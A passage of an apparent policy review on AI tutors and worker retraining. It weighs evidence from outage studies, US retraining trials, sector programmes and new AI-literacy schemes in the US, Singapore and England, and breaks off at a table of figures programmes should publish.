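The outcome also depends on whether the person or the AI does the practising. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that the Turkish pupils who had ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in the exam. It also describes a trial in which 968 participants practised communicating with empathy themselves, while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the skills measured.

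Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of an AI tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test what support agents had learned from using it on the job. During these outages, agents still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool. The benefit was small for an outage one month after the tool arrived and larger after three months, so the agents appear to have learned from it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start got faster, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

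These figures may be unreliable. In normal hours the tool cut chat length by only 10% to 15%, so the figures, taken literally, imply that agents were faster without it than with it. More likely, outages were too rare for their effect to be measured precisely, or the chats that came in during them were easier. Shorter chats are also not always better, and the researchers had no record of whether the chats during outages solved the customer's problem.

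Closely following the AI helped the support agents learn, whereas copying from it did little for the Chinese students. This may be because agents send the suggested replies to customers and see their reactions many times a day, while a student who pastes an answer into an assignment gets no such feedback.

### When working better with AI counts as adapting

Narrowing the gap in work done with AI helps workers who will keep both the tool and the job. A firm that builds AI into its payroll software has little reason to care whether its clerks could do the work without AI. A clerk who left school early and now makes about as few mistakes as a graduate colleague has adapted, even if she would fall behind him if the software failed. The support agents were in this position, since outages were rare and short.

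A worker who relies on an AI tool also needs it to be available in her next job. Many American workers have employers that provide no AI tools, and some have employers that forbid them. A worker who moves to such a firm can use only the skills she has without AI. She also has to rely on those skills in certificate exams and job interviews that don't allow AI, which matters most to people who are changing occupations.

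A worker also has to notice when the AI is wrong. In the game theory course, GPT-4o often made mistakes on the harder questions, and students seldom corrected them. Newer models do much better on the same questions, so these mistakes will be less common. But the programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors, and an employer may hold the worker responsible for the errors that remain. People who know less about a subject are probably the least able to spot them.

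It is harder to judge from these experiments whether the job will last. Of the Argentine participants who used the chatbot, 64% pasted its full text into their final reply. That is partly why the gap narrowed so much, but it also gives employers reason to wonder what the person adds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a company whose new agents become more productive might hire more of them or look for a system that replaces them. They had no data on wages or how many people the company employed.

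AI could also help less educated people get jobs they could not get before. Less educated Argentines with a chatbot outperformed more educated ones without it, and an employer who noticed might drop a degree requirement. But more educated applicants can use a chatbot too, and when both groups had one, the more educated still did slightly better. These experiments don't show whether employers would pay for the work or hire the person who did it.

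Being able to do a job well with AI no longer helps if the job disappears. A call-centre worker who wants to become a bookkeeper can use AI to study, and probably to keep the books later, but she first has to learn enough to pass the exam and notice when the accounts are wrong. Of the experiments with workers, only the data from the outages show what people retained after months of using AI in their jobs. Those agents had learned to handle customers' questions faster in the job they already had.

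## Evaluations of retraining and who is paid for new skills

A call-centre worker who passes a bookkeeping exam is better off only if a firm then hires her and pays her more than she would have earned otherwise. For decades, economists have measured whether this happens by following people through job-training programmes. Human instructors taught nearly all of these courses, but the results are still the best guide to when learning leads to better-paid work.

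### General public training

The main public scheme in the United States is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which replaced the similar Workforce Investment Act in 2014. Local job centres help people look for work and pay for some to take courses. The Department of Labor (2018) published a randomised trial of the earlier scheme in 28 randomly chosen parts of the country.

From late 2011 to early 2013, job centres in these areas randomly assigned eligible jobseekers to three groups. The full-service group could get training money, advice from staff and the basic services open to everyone. For 15 months, the advice group could get everything except training money. The basic group could get only the basic services.

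Over the next two and a half years, the full-service group earned no more than the advice group. But many people in the advice group paid for training themselves or found money elsewhere, and 41% of them took some training, compared with 50% of the full-service group. Even if training raised each trainee's earnings by 20%, the groups' average earnings would have differed by less than 2% (0.2 × 0.09), which a trial of this kind could hardly detect. Wilson (2019), in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, a post for the National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more training, stressed that the study reaches no conclusion about vocational training either way. The Department of Labor also calls the evidence inconclusive, though it thinks the results point towards no gain.

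Other figures from the trial suggest why the gain might be small. Only 41% of people in the full-service group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. About one in five trainees left before finishing, because they had found work, fallen ill, become pregnant, or run into problems with money or logistics.

Advice had a clearer effect. The advice group earned 7% more than the basic group over three years in employers' records, and 20% more over 30 months in people's own reports. They received only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help on average, which seems too little to explain the gain by itself, but they also attended more workshops, took more skills assessments and were more likely to get help with expenses. Among those who trained, people in the advice group were more likely to earn a credential, perhaps because counsellors steered them towards better courses. A free AI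 tutor is closer to training money than to advice, since it helps more with learning a subject than with choosing one worth learning.

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs, who has posts at Google DeepMind and Oxford, and Canedy (2026) analysed 23 million records of people who left WIOA programmes in more recent years. Most had come for help finding work, and only about 5% received any retraining. Among people whose jobs before and after were recorded, 45% had returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Jacobs and Canedy scored each person from −1 to 1 by combining the change in pay with the change in how routine the work was. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up about where they had started on this measure.

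The records have no control group, and Jacobs and Canedy could score only people who found work, so they expect the true results to be worse. Employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, had the best results. But apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training, and part of their success may come from employers choosing who gets in.

About 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers, at a total cost of around $500 million, or $2,500 each. They choose from more than 75,000 courses without information that would let them compare how earlier students fared. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of participants end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant.

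### Training for one industry

Since the late 1980s, community organisations have developed more focused programmes, which researchers call sector programmes. The organisations pick an industry with good jobs to fill and work with its employers to find out which skills are scarce. They teach those skills, along with interview technique and workplace habits, and keep in touch with trainees after they start work.

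*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of eight sector programmes with 6,465 participants in total. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree, and more than three quarters were Black or Hispanic. The table shows how much more people earned if they were offered a place. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include people who never finished.

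| Evaluation | Jobs the training led to | Gain in the second year | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up, for people aged 18 to 24 | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34%, in the fifth year |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study, three programmes | IT, health care, manufacturing, construction | 29% | Second year only |
| WorkAdvance, four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental work | 14% | 12%, in the sixth year |
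| Project Quest | Health care | Slightly negative, since most people were still studying | 15%, in the eleventh year |

These gains are among the largest researchers have found for American job training, and they lasted, whereas earlier programmes' gains tended to fade. Three other programmes for young people raised earnings by less than 10% after three or four years.

Most of the earnings gain from WorkAdvance came from better jobs. In the second and third years, people with a place in the program earned 13% more than the control group but were in work for only 5% more of the time. About 45% had found a job in the industry they trained for, compared with 21% of the control group.

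The choice of industry also seems to matter a great deal for earnings. Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York, taught IT for 15 weeks and raised earnings by 31%. One of the most common jobs among its trainees was network administrator, which pays over $60,000 a year on average. St Nick's Alliance, another New York provider, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. Its trainees moved into those industries, but the jobs paid about the same as other work they could get, and their earnings hardly changed. Even an excellent AI tutor would probably do little for people's earnings if it trained them for a badly paid occupation.

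Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed some people in jobs before training them, but thought this worked poorly and switched to training first. People who joined after the switch seem to have gained more, which would suggest that the training matters as well as the introductions to employers. But the difference is not statistically significant, and the providers did not randomly assign who was trained first.

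Sector programmes can raise trainees' earnings by more than they cost. Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, and its trainees earned $28,661 more than the control group over five years. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of other applicants for the same jobs. In a French experiment, job-search help mostly shifted jobs from one young person to another where unemployment was high, but not where employers were short of staff. Katz and colleagues expect less displacement from sector programmes because they target growing industries, but none of the trials they reviewed could test this.

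### Why successful programmes turn people away

J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* lists screening applicants for basic skills and motivation first among the features that the most effective programmes share. Applicants to the WorkAdvance providers needed the reading and mathematics skills of a pupil aged between about 11 and 16, depending on the provider, and Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Some applicants had to pass a drug test. Compulsory interviews and sessions before enrolment also tended to screen out less determined applicants.

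Screening alone cannot have produced the gains, because the control group had passed the same screen. But it does limit whom the results apply to. The national trial of public training took in many people whom a sector programme might have refused, and about a quarter of them had not worked in the previous five years. The trials therefore do not show how much of the difference in results comes from better programmes and how much from applicants who were readier to benefit.

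If a programme with an entry test raises the earnings of the people it admits by 14%, it can bring the stronger readers without degrees closer to graduates. People who fail the test gain nothing and fall further behind those who pass. In the OECD's survey, 31% of adults had weak literacy, numeracy or both, and many of them would probably fail.

How far a programme could relax its entry rules depends on why screening helps. One reason is that people with weak arithmetic cannot follow a fast technical course, and better preparation would let more of them in. Katz and colleagues also suggest that screening makes employers more willing to consider people without the usual background, because the programme has in effect vouched for them. If employers rely on this screening, admitting everyone could make the certificate worth less to every trainee.

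Project Quest, a programme in San Antonio, Texas, offers some hope for people who are less prepared for retraining. It supports participants through one to three years of full-time college courses, and for longer if they first need to improve their reading and mathematics. Few people with children and rent to pay can study for that long without help. Participants earned slightly less than the control group in the first two years, but 17% more on average from the third year to the eleventh.

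Pursuit, a New York programme that prepares people for technology jobs, reports that its trainees' average pay rose from $18,000 to $85,000. J-PAL North America (2022) planned a randomised trial with Pursuit because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of how trainees were selected. The trial aimed partly to test whether such large gains continue when a programme screens less strictly and expands.

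### Workers from jobs that AI can do

Most of these trials recruited people because they were poor or out of work, whatever their last job had been. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who had worked in occupations with many tasks that AI could do. Common examples were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. A Harvard interview with one of the researchers (2025) lists movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers as examples of occupations with few such tasks.

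Hyman and colleagues used the same kind of WIOA records as Jacobs and Canedy, linked to earnings for three quarters before and after the programme. The latest version of their study covers 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024. They matched each trainee with someone who had received only help with job search, had left the programme in the same year, and had previously worked in the same broad occupational group with similar exposure to AI. The matches were also as close as possible in age, sex, education, income, place and several other respects.

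In the first version, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, a gain of roughly 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees from highly exposed occupations who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the average for their group.

An exposed occupation here means one whose tasks AI could do, not a job in the AI industry. Bookkeeping probably qualifies, since much of it is sorting and checking records. A call-centre worker who trains as a bookkeeper may therefore be making the less rewarding kind of move.

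The latest version of the study reports that the gain for people from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute most of the increase to moves into less exposed occupations and a smaller part to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The size of these gains is open to doubt. The first version's main analysis covers about 108,000 of 1.67 million periods of training, because many states do not record occupations and the researchers needed complete records. It leaves out people who did not find work, although including them hardly changed the result. Training was also not randomly assigned. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions about who gets training add an element of chance, and trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand. But caseworkers may favour people who seem likely to finish. In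 the Swiss voucher experiment, a careful comparison of course-takers with similar people showed a small pay gain that the randomised comparison did not.

The gains were largest when American employers were desperate for staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally pass over. If AI put many clerks out of work at once, they would be looking for jobs when employers had plenty of applicants to choose from. However, a review of more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes around the world found that they tend to work better when unemployment is high, so the effect of timing is still in dispute.

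Many exposed workers could probably manage without a public programme. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in occupations that rate above average. Retraining matters most for the other 10.8 million.

### What an AI tutor could change

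An AI tutor would make teaching cheaper, but teaching is often not the largest cost of retraining. In the Department of Labor trial, the net cost of training came mainly from the earnings people gave up while they studied. A tutor would therefore help more by shortening a course, or letting people take it while working, than by only replacing a paid instructor. People who finished a course in that trial typically took about five months, and no study has yet shown how much of that time an AI tutor could save.

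Simulated practice could also improve retraining. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, suggests that it may suit adults who did badly in ordinary classrooms. Truck-driving schools already use simulators, and a trainee for an IT help desk could rehearse with a chatbot that plays a confused customer. The report warns that many adults would still need human teaching assistants and advisers, and a good internet connection.

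AI tutors may be most useful before a retraining programme starts. Someone who narrowly fails a sector programme's mathematics test has a specific thing to learn, a deadline and a place to win. Few of the people who ignored free tutoring had all three. If programmes screen applicants mainly because weaker ones cannot keep up, an AI tutor could help them admit a wider range of people without weakening their results. A programme could test this cheaply by offering a tutor to a random half of the applicants it rejects and comparing how many in each half pass the second time.

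Other obstacles lie outside the lesson. Jacobs and Canedy include childcare and lost income among the main barriers to taking part. In the national trial, only about 20% of the full-service group received any help with expenses such as childcare, transport or uniforms. An AI tutor on a phone might reduce travel costs, but it does not replace lost income.

Employers also have to believe that the person has the skill. At Per Scholas, 54% of people offered a place gained a relevant certificate, compared with 8% of the control group. Staff also recommended trainees to firms they knew. A person who studies alone with a chatbot has no program staff to recommend them, and any certificate from the chatbot's maker would start without employers' trust.

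Vacancies depend on the local economy. Scores in Jacobs and Canedy's study ranged from 0 to 0.58 across local areas, although half of the areas scored between 0.03 and 0.13. They also point out that there may be too few secure, well-paid jobs to retrain for. The evidence on whether AI is already reducing junior office jobs is mixed. American payroll data show some signs of less hiring of young people in exposed occupations, while studies in Denmark and Australia give little reason to blame AI.

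### No trial of earnings

No published trial appears to have randomly offered adults AI-delivered training and then compared their later earnings with those of people who were not offered it. This is the largest gap in the evidence. The trials of AI tutors measured test scores, mostly of schoolchildren, and the trials that measured earnings tested human teaching. Chen (2025), in *Shaping the Future of Work*, a research review for the non-profit Social Finance, found little careful research of any kind on how well AI tools work for adult learners.

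The closest evidence is an experiment in which researchers offered AI help with writing CVs to a random selection of almost half a million jobseekers on an online labour platform. Those offered the help were more likely to find work and earned higher wages, and employers seemed no less satisfied with them. The jobseekers had presented themselves better without learning a new trade. Chen adds that the long-term result is unknown, and the advantage may disappear if every applicant's CV improves.

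A trial of AI-delivered training would have to be large. WorkAdvance measured an earnings gain of about 13% in a trial of more than 2,500 people. If adding an AI tutor to such a programme changed earnings by a third as much, a trial would need more than 22,000 people, about nine times as many, to measure the change with the same relative precision. Such a trial is feasible, because that is fewer than one in eight of the people who receive training vouchers each year, and state records already track their pay. It would need several years of follow-up, since Project Quest looked like a failure for its first two years.

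### Workers, owners and cheap expertise

Even if AI taught everyone equally well and less educated workers caught up, the gap between their incomes and other people's could still grow, because some people also receive income from capital, such as shares and business profits. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, makes this argument in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh, 2026). When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker for it goes to whoever owns the AI or the firm that uses it. He cites a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and those higher returns compound for the households that are already wealthiest.

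Leigh sees an important difference between AI and earlier machines. Factories bought their own electrical machinery, but most firms now rent AI from a few large companies, which could charge the whole economy for access.

Both gaps can change at once, as in this invented example. A manager earns $60,000 in wages and $20,000 from investments, and a clerk earns $30,000 in wages and has no investments. AI helps the clerk more at work, so her pay rises by 10% and the manager's by 5%, while investment income rises by 50%.

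| | Manager | Clerk | Manager's income as a multiple of the clerk's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages before | $60,000 | $30,000 | 2.0 |
| Wages after | $63,000 | $33,000 | 1.9 |
| Total income before | $80,000 | $30,000 | 2.7 |
| Total income after | $93,000 | $33,000 | 2.8 |

The wage gap narrows slightly, but the income gap widens because the clerk owns no shares, and no amount of training would have prevented that.

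The hopeful reply is that AI could lower the price of expertise and so raise the value of workers with some training but not the most. The National Academies describe a scenario in which AI lets nurse practitioners, electricians and mechanics handle cases that used to need someone more highly trained. They could then charge for harder work, and customers would pay less for it. Leigh accepts much of this. He points to the experiments with customer-support agents and Argentine adults, in which AI helped the less skilled most, and thinks the extra pay for education and experience might fall.

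Whether it does depends on pay, which those experiments did not measure. According to Chen, workers in Denmark who took up chatbots saw no change in their earnings or hours. If workers produce more for the same wage, the gain goes to their employer or to customers. Workers would have a better chance of sharing it if staff were scarce, they had a union or a rival firm was willing to hire them.

Sector programmes raised earnings by moving people into occupations that paid well because the skills were scarce. If AI makes those skills common, people already in less skilled jobs may benefit, but someone who spends a year training as an IT technician could find that the job pays less than when she started. Gains from sector programmes have lasted as long as 11 years, but those programmes began well before chatbots.

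Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* expects AI to affect jobs unevenly, and so favours targeted policy over sweeping intervention. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues for helping workers now, despite uncertainty about the pace of job losses. The two positions are compatible, but a targeted policy has to identify the workers who need help. Call-centre staff are obvious candidates because AI could do many of their tasks.

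### The choices open to call-centre workers

Customer service representatives were among the most common AI-exposed workers in Hyman and colleagues' data. Trainees from exposed jobs gained mainly by moving into less exposed occupations, but the jobs closest to call-centre work are often exposed too. A call-centre worker who becomes an office clerk or a cashier is still in a job that AI could do, and may have to move again.

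Many people seem to stay close to the work they know. Among WIOA participants, 45% returned to their old industry, though that figure covers workers of every kind. Some may lack the money or time to train for anything else, and others may take whatever similar job is available because it uses skills they already have.

Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens countries such as India and the Philippines, which sell services of this kind abroad. None of the sector trials took place in such countries, where a free AI tutor might be the only training many call-centre workers could get. As long as their employers still need staff, these workers may do better by learning to use AI in their current jobs than by retraining for office jobs that AI could also do.

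## Programmes that try to reach people who would not sign up

Call-centre workers who stay in their jobs may need only a few hours of training in how to use AI at work. In 2026 the American, Singaporean and British governments began to offer such training free, and England is also developing AI tutors for schools. None of the four schemes in the table appears to have published how many people have taken part, so the last column shows only plans and potential audiences.

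| Scheme | Intended for | How people join | What they get | Numbers announced in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US text-message course, March 2026 | All workers, especially those unsure about AI | Text a word to a short number | Seven lessons of about 10 minutes | 330 million people |
| Singapore's AI courses, September 2026 | Citizens aged 18 and over | Sign up for a course | Six months of a paid AI tool | None |
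| Barnsley, England, August and November 2026 | Care workers, builders, women returning to work, jobseekers | Through employers, a college, community groups and the jobcentre | Training at work or nearby, some with paid placements | 140 staff in six firms, 100 residents, 20 small businesses |
| England's AI tutoring tools, due in 2027 | All pupils, with a focus on disadvantaged ones | Through schools | An AI tutor that follows the national curriculum | Up to 450,000 pupils a year |

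### Text messages and free subscriptions

The US Department of Labor launched Make America AI-Ready, a text-message course, on 24 March 2026. People join by texting "READY" to a five-digit number, then get a lesson, a quiz and a practical challenge each day for a week. The department chose text messages so that people without a laptop or much internet access could take part. It said it designed the course for Americans "a little fearful of or unsure about AI" (Axios, *Labor Department launches AI literacy course*, 2026).

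*Make America AI Ready* (Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026), a review on a Princeton University blog, praised the course's format, its repeated advice to check what AI produces, and its playful challenges, which help people get past their first nervousness. But when the reviewers gave right and wrong answers to the quizzes, they got much the same replies. The course therefore lacks the main advantage of an AI tutor, which is responding to a learner's own mistakes. The challenges also send people to chatbots and websites, so someone without internet access can read the lessons but can't do most of the practice.

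People still have to hear about the course and want it enough to send the text. The course mostly helps people who do not know how to use chatbots, but in Pew's survey, lack of interest was a more common reason for not using them than not knowing how. Officials who already deal with jobseekers may be able to do more than publicity can, and California's employment agency sent the details to workforce services in a notice (Employment Development Department's *DOL Free Artificial Intelligence Literacy Course* (2026)).

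Arist, the company that delivers the course, puts its audience at 330 million Americans, roughly the whole population. About a week after the launch, the department reported very positive feedback but gave no numbers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOL’s AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout*. Arist's chief executive said at a conference that early data showed a large rise in AI use, but he also gave no figures, according to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026). Personal use of AI was already rising quickly among less educated Americans without such a course, so a rise among people who took it would prove little about the course's effect. The course also surveys people's AI use after they complete it, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

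On 16 September the Singapore government's skills agency launched a list of more than 200 AI courses from about 30 providers, and eligible citizens who attend one receive a six-month subscription to a tool such as ChatGPT Plus or Google AI Pro (Tan (2026), in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*). A 12-question online quiz helps people find the right level. Requiring a course first probably prevents some waste, but it limits the free subscriptions to people willing to take one, and educated people are the most likely to do that. Basic chatbots are already free, so a paid version is most useful to people who use AI enough to reach the free version's limits.

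Singapore's trade union federation offers members up to half off selected AI tools in a two-year pilot (Mothership's *NTUC to offer up to 50% subscription subsidy for selected AI tools* (2026)). This too lowers a price, and lower prices did little to bring in the least educated in the Swiss voucher experiment. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, acknowledges on a page about the free subscriptions that generic courses are hard to apply to a particular job, and that people go back to their old ways of working if nobody follows up.

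### Barnsley's workplaces

The scheme in Barnsley, a former coal-mining town in northern England, does the most to take training to people instead of waiting for them to sign up. On 3 November the government announced more than £800,000 for four projects there (Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026)). Barnsley College will take mobile training units to hospital and social care staff. The company Atheni will train 140 people, most of them aged 40 or over, in six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms. Another project will work with the local YMCA and other groups to train 100 residents, including women returning to work, and a fourth will help 20 small businesses adopt AI.

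Older workers and manual workers are among the least likely to train or use AI, so Atheni's project seems well targeted. It will also give them a use for what they learn, because it builds the AI around each firm's own documents to help with quotes, tenders and safety paperwork. But managers and office staff usually write the quotes and tenders. If they take most of the 140 places, the project could reach the right firms but miss their shop-floor workers.

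Two earlier Barnsley schemes show how entry conditions can limit who a programme reaches (Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026)). In one, jobcentres refer jobseekers to a course on using AI to find vacancies and prepare applications, but the course is for people already comfortable with technology. The other, the AI Career Launchpad, combines six months of training with paid placements at local employers, which looks more like the American sector programmes that raised earnings. But the training is linked to a Level 4 apprenticeship, one level above the exams English pupils take at 18, so it will probably suit people who did fairly well at school.

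### AI tutors for 450,000 disadvantaged pupils

The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (January 2026) counts pupils in England on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 (ages 13 to 16). A later government page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, gives the same figure for Years 9 and 10 alone. Two year groups contain about two thirds as many pupils as three, so if the January figure is right, the later one should be nearer 300,000. Both figures assume that every eligible pupil uses the tools. If only 15% did, the share that Khan Academy reports for Khanmigo, the number would fall from 450,000 to 67,500.

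In April the government invited up to eight companies to develop and test AI tutoring tools in schools for £300,000 each (UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). Google won one of the contracts, but the government replaced it with PA Consulting within weeks because the two sides could not agree terms (Kenney (2026), in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*). The other seven companies include Eedi and Medly, whose AI tutors schools have already tried. It is not yet clear how closely teachers will supervise the tools, and the professional body for tutors fears that they will lack human oversight (Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*).

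Every bidder had to show how its tool would help disadvantaged pupils, but the tools are for all pupils, so equal use would narrow the gap only if disadvantaged pupils gained more. They might, because richer families can already pay for private tutors, so their children may need an AI tutor less. Medly's own trial was far too small to show whether disadvantaged pupils gain more. The government also wants pupils to use the tools outside lessons, when they would have to choose to start.

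The suppliers will report on their own tools' impact at the end of the pilot. This is a weak safeguard, since another government-funded pilot found in September that most companies' claims about their educational software were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*). The government has also promised its own trials, which will cover disadvantaged pupils.

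The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes separate randomised trials, planned for spring and summer 2027, that should provide more evidence, with a particular focus on disadvantaged pupils. In one, pupils in up to 63 schools will revise science with a guided chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or no AI, and all will be tested without AI one to two weeks later. But the trials use Google's and Microsoft's general chatbots, and the government plans to offer its own tools nationally in the same year.

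### Paid time and people whom the learner trusts

Paid time for training has the strongest indirect support among the methods that might reach people who don't volunteer. Most job-related courses already take place in working hours, lack of time is the obstacle adults report most often, and employers' encouragement narrowed the gaps in chatbot use in Denmark. None of this evidence comes from an experiment comparing workers given paid time with workers given the same tutor without it, so the size of the effect on less educated workers is unknown.

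If workers were given paid time to learn, the software would cost much less than the wages. One paid hour a week for 48 weeks costs £624 for someone on £13 an hour, while Khan Academy with its AI tutor cost about $15 per pupil per year in Tennessee. A government that wants cleaners to have this time may therefore need to cover some of the wages.

People with bad memories of school may be easier to reach through someone they trust. British unions appoint learning representatives, employees trained to advise their colleagues about courses. A warehouse worker may admit to one of them that he struggles with percentages, something he would hide from his manager.

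The evidence for this kind of outreach is thin and mixed. At the Aspire schools, reminders worked only when they went to a parent. But Aaron Lim's trouble recruiting lower-income people through social workers in Singapore suggests that a trusted go-between is not always enough. Offering telephone advice from strangers made no difference to the use of Swiss vouchers. A union could test the effect of its representatives by introducing them first in a random half of its workplaces and comparing who enrols in each half.

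McDonald, in *It's dumb to leave adults lagging in the AI revolution*, argues for local adult education on similar grounds. She runs Holex, which represents adult education providers, so she has an interest in the answer. She points out that adults with weak digital skills need help finding a use for AI that matters to them, which a text message can hardly provide.

### Human tutors who speak first

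*Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) examines whether human tutors should approach struggling pupils or wait for them to ask. The study covered 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at one American middle school. In autumn 2024 they practised mathematics on IXL, a program that adjusts exercises to each pupil. The researchers call it an AI tutor, but it does not teach through conversation.

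In spring 2025, university students joined the sessions as tutors by video call twice a week. Tutors visited pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, without waiting to be asked. Each of these tutors had about four pupils and 7.5 minutes for each. The other pupils could ask for help from a tutor who served about ten of them. The table shows how fast pupils' scores on a standard test grew, where 1 is the national norm for their grade.

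| Pupils | Growth in autumn, software only | Growth in spring, with human tutors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the median, tutor came unasked | 1.19 | 2.18 | +0.99 |
| Near the median, help on request | 1.46 | 1.70 | +0.24 |
| All below the median, tutor came unasked | 1.13 | 1.79 | +0.66 |
| All at or above the median, help on request | 1.66 | 1.54 | −0.12 |

Weaker pupils' growth rose by about 0.75 more than stronger pupils' growth, equivalent to 2 or 3 points on the test, or roughly 0.1 to 0.2 SD. That would usefully narrow the gap with only a few minutes of attention per session. Pupils also practised for 25% longer, about eight more minutes a week.

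No group continued with software alone in the spring, so something other than the tutors that changed between the terms could have caused the rise. The winter test also marked both the end of one period and the start of the next, so a group that did unusually badly that day would seem to have improved slowly before the tutors came and quickly afterwards.

The gains also varied by grade. Average scores in grade 5 rose by 13 points between winter and spring, compared with a norm of 4. This is nearly one standard deviation in about two months, which is too much to credit to the tutoring. Scores in grades 6 and 7 rose no faster than the norm.

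The study's most rigorous comparison is between pupils just below and just above the median, who were nearly alike but got different kinds of help. Their growth did not differ significantly. The researchers did not try on-request help with the weakest pupils, so the study cannot show that those pupils needed a tutor to start the conversation. Within IXL, the stronger pupils pulled further ahead in the number of skills they mastered.

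Stronger evidence supports having a human tutor at all. Gurung and colleagues describe a year-long randomised trial in which pupils worked in groups of four. A person taught two of them while the other two used software, and the pairs swapped on alternate days. Their state test scores rose by 0.23 SD, compared with 0.26 SD in a trial of more expensive full-time human tutoring. A remote version raised scores by only 0.05 SD on average. In the reading platform study, tutors who offered encouragement without teaching did not improve reading.

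A college could run an adult evening class in much the same way, with one tutor moving among the learners who are struggling while the rest ask for help when they need it. This would get help to the weakest learners, who often don't ask for it, but only to those who come to the class.

### Defaults and whole groups

A tool can be offered by default by coming installed on a work computer, opening when someone logs in, or starting a conversation when the learner makes a mistake. Pupils wrote to Khanmigo no more often once its window opened by itself, but pupils in the LearnLM trial, where help arrived after a wrong answer, did well. Khanmigo's redesign is closer to the approach in the LearnLM trial.

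Defaults can give people access to a tutor without requiring them to sign up, but they probably do much less to keep people learning. Supporters of defaults often cite pensions, where automatic enrolment has greatly increased saving. Unlike pension contributions, which continue without any action from the saver, learning takes effort in every session.

Enrolling a whole group goes further. If a care home puts all its staff on a course during their shifts, nobody has to volunteer or explain to colleagues why they need it. The best evidence comes from schools. In India, supervised sessions greatly increased practice on Khan Academy. In Nigeria, half of eligible pupils did not volunteer, and enrolment by class would have included them. But many pupils with scheduled sessions on the reading platform hardly used it.

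### Objections to targeting and compulsion

Targeted schemes cost more than open offers. Suppose a town has 1,000 graduates and 1,000 people with little schooling. An open offer of an AI tutor, at £10 a user, attracts 600 graduates and 200 of the others, and costs £8,000. A targeted scheme with outreach and paid time costs £300 a user, attracts 500 of the less educated and costs £150,000. The extra 300 less educated learners cost about £470 each, much more than the open offer's £10 a user but well below the $2,500 average cost of an American training voucher. Because the software is cheap, a targeted scheme saves little by excluding graduates who would have learned anyway, so the case for targeting depends on reaching people who would otherwise stay away.

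Targeting can also embarrass the people it is meant to help. A letter inviting someone to a course because they read badly may remind them why they disliked school. Barnsley's projects largely avoid this by choosing firms and occupations rather than individuals, and the tutoring study avoided it by giving every pupil a tutor. This makes the targeting less precise, since some people in a chosen firm will be graduates.

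Compulsory training is easy to do badly. People in low-status jobs are already more likely to train because they have to, often on short courses about safety procedures. Workers may especially resent being made to train in AI. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, raised concerns with NPR that workers might be training a product that will take their jobs, and that employers might demand unrealistic output. Castleman and colleagues also found that the government's course says little about AI in hiring, monitoring and layoffs.

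Some of this resentment comes from what employers do with AI, and better teaching won't remove it. A programme can still avoid forcing anyone to learn by requiring the employer to provide the hour and letting workers decline it. Fewer of the workers who most dislike courses will then take part, but someone who types just enough to get through the session learns little anyway.

Universal offers are simpler to run and benefit voters of every kind. That wide benefit has some political value, because spending on adult education has proved easy to cut. McDonald cites an Institute for Fiscal Studies finding that English funding for classroom-based adult education would be more than 40% below its 2009–10 level by 2024–25. A government can keep the offer open to all, as Singapore does with SkillsFuture Credit, and spend its outreach money on the people least likely to enrol. The gap can still narrow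 if the outreach brings in enough of them.

### Figures that programmes should publish

Each scheme needs to publish four figures so that others can judge its effect on gaps. It should report each figure separately for people who did not finish upper secondary school, people who did, and graduates. For pupils, it could use free school meal status and earlier results instead of education.

| Figure | What to count | Misleading figure that it replaces |
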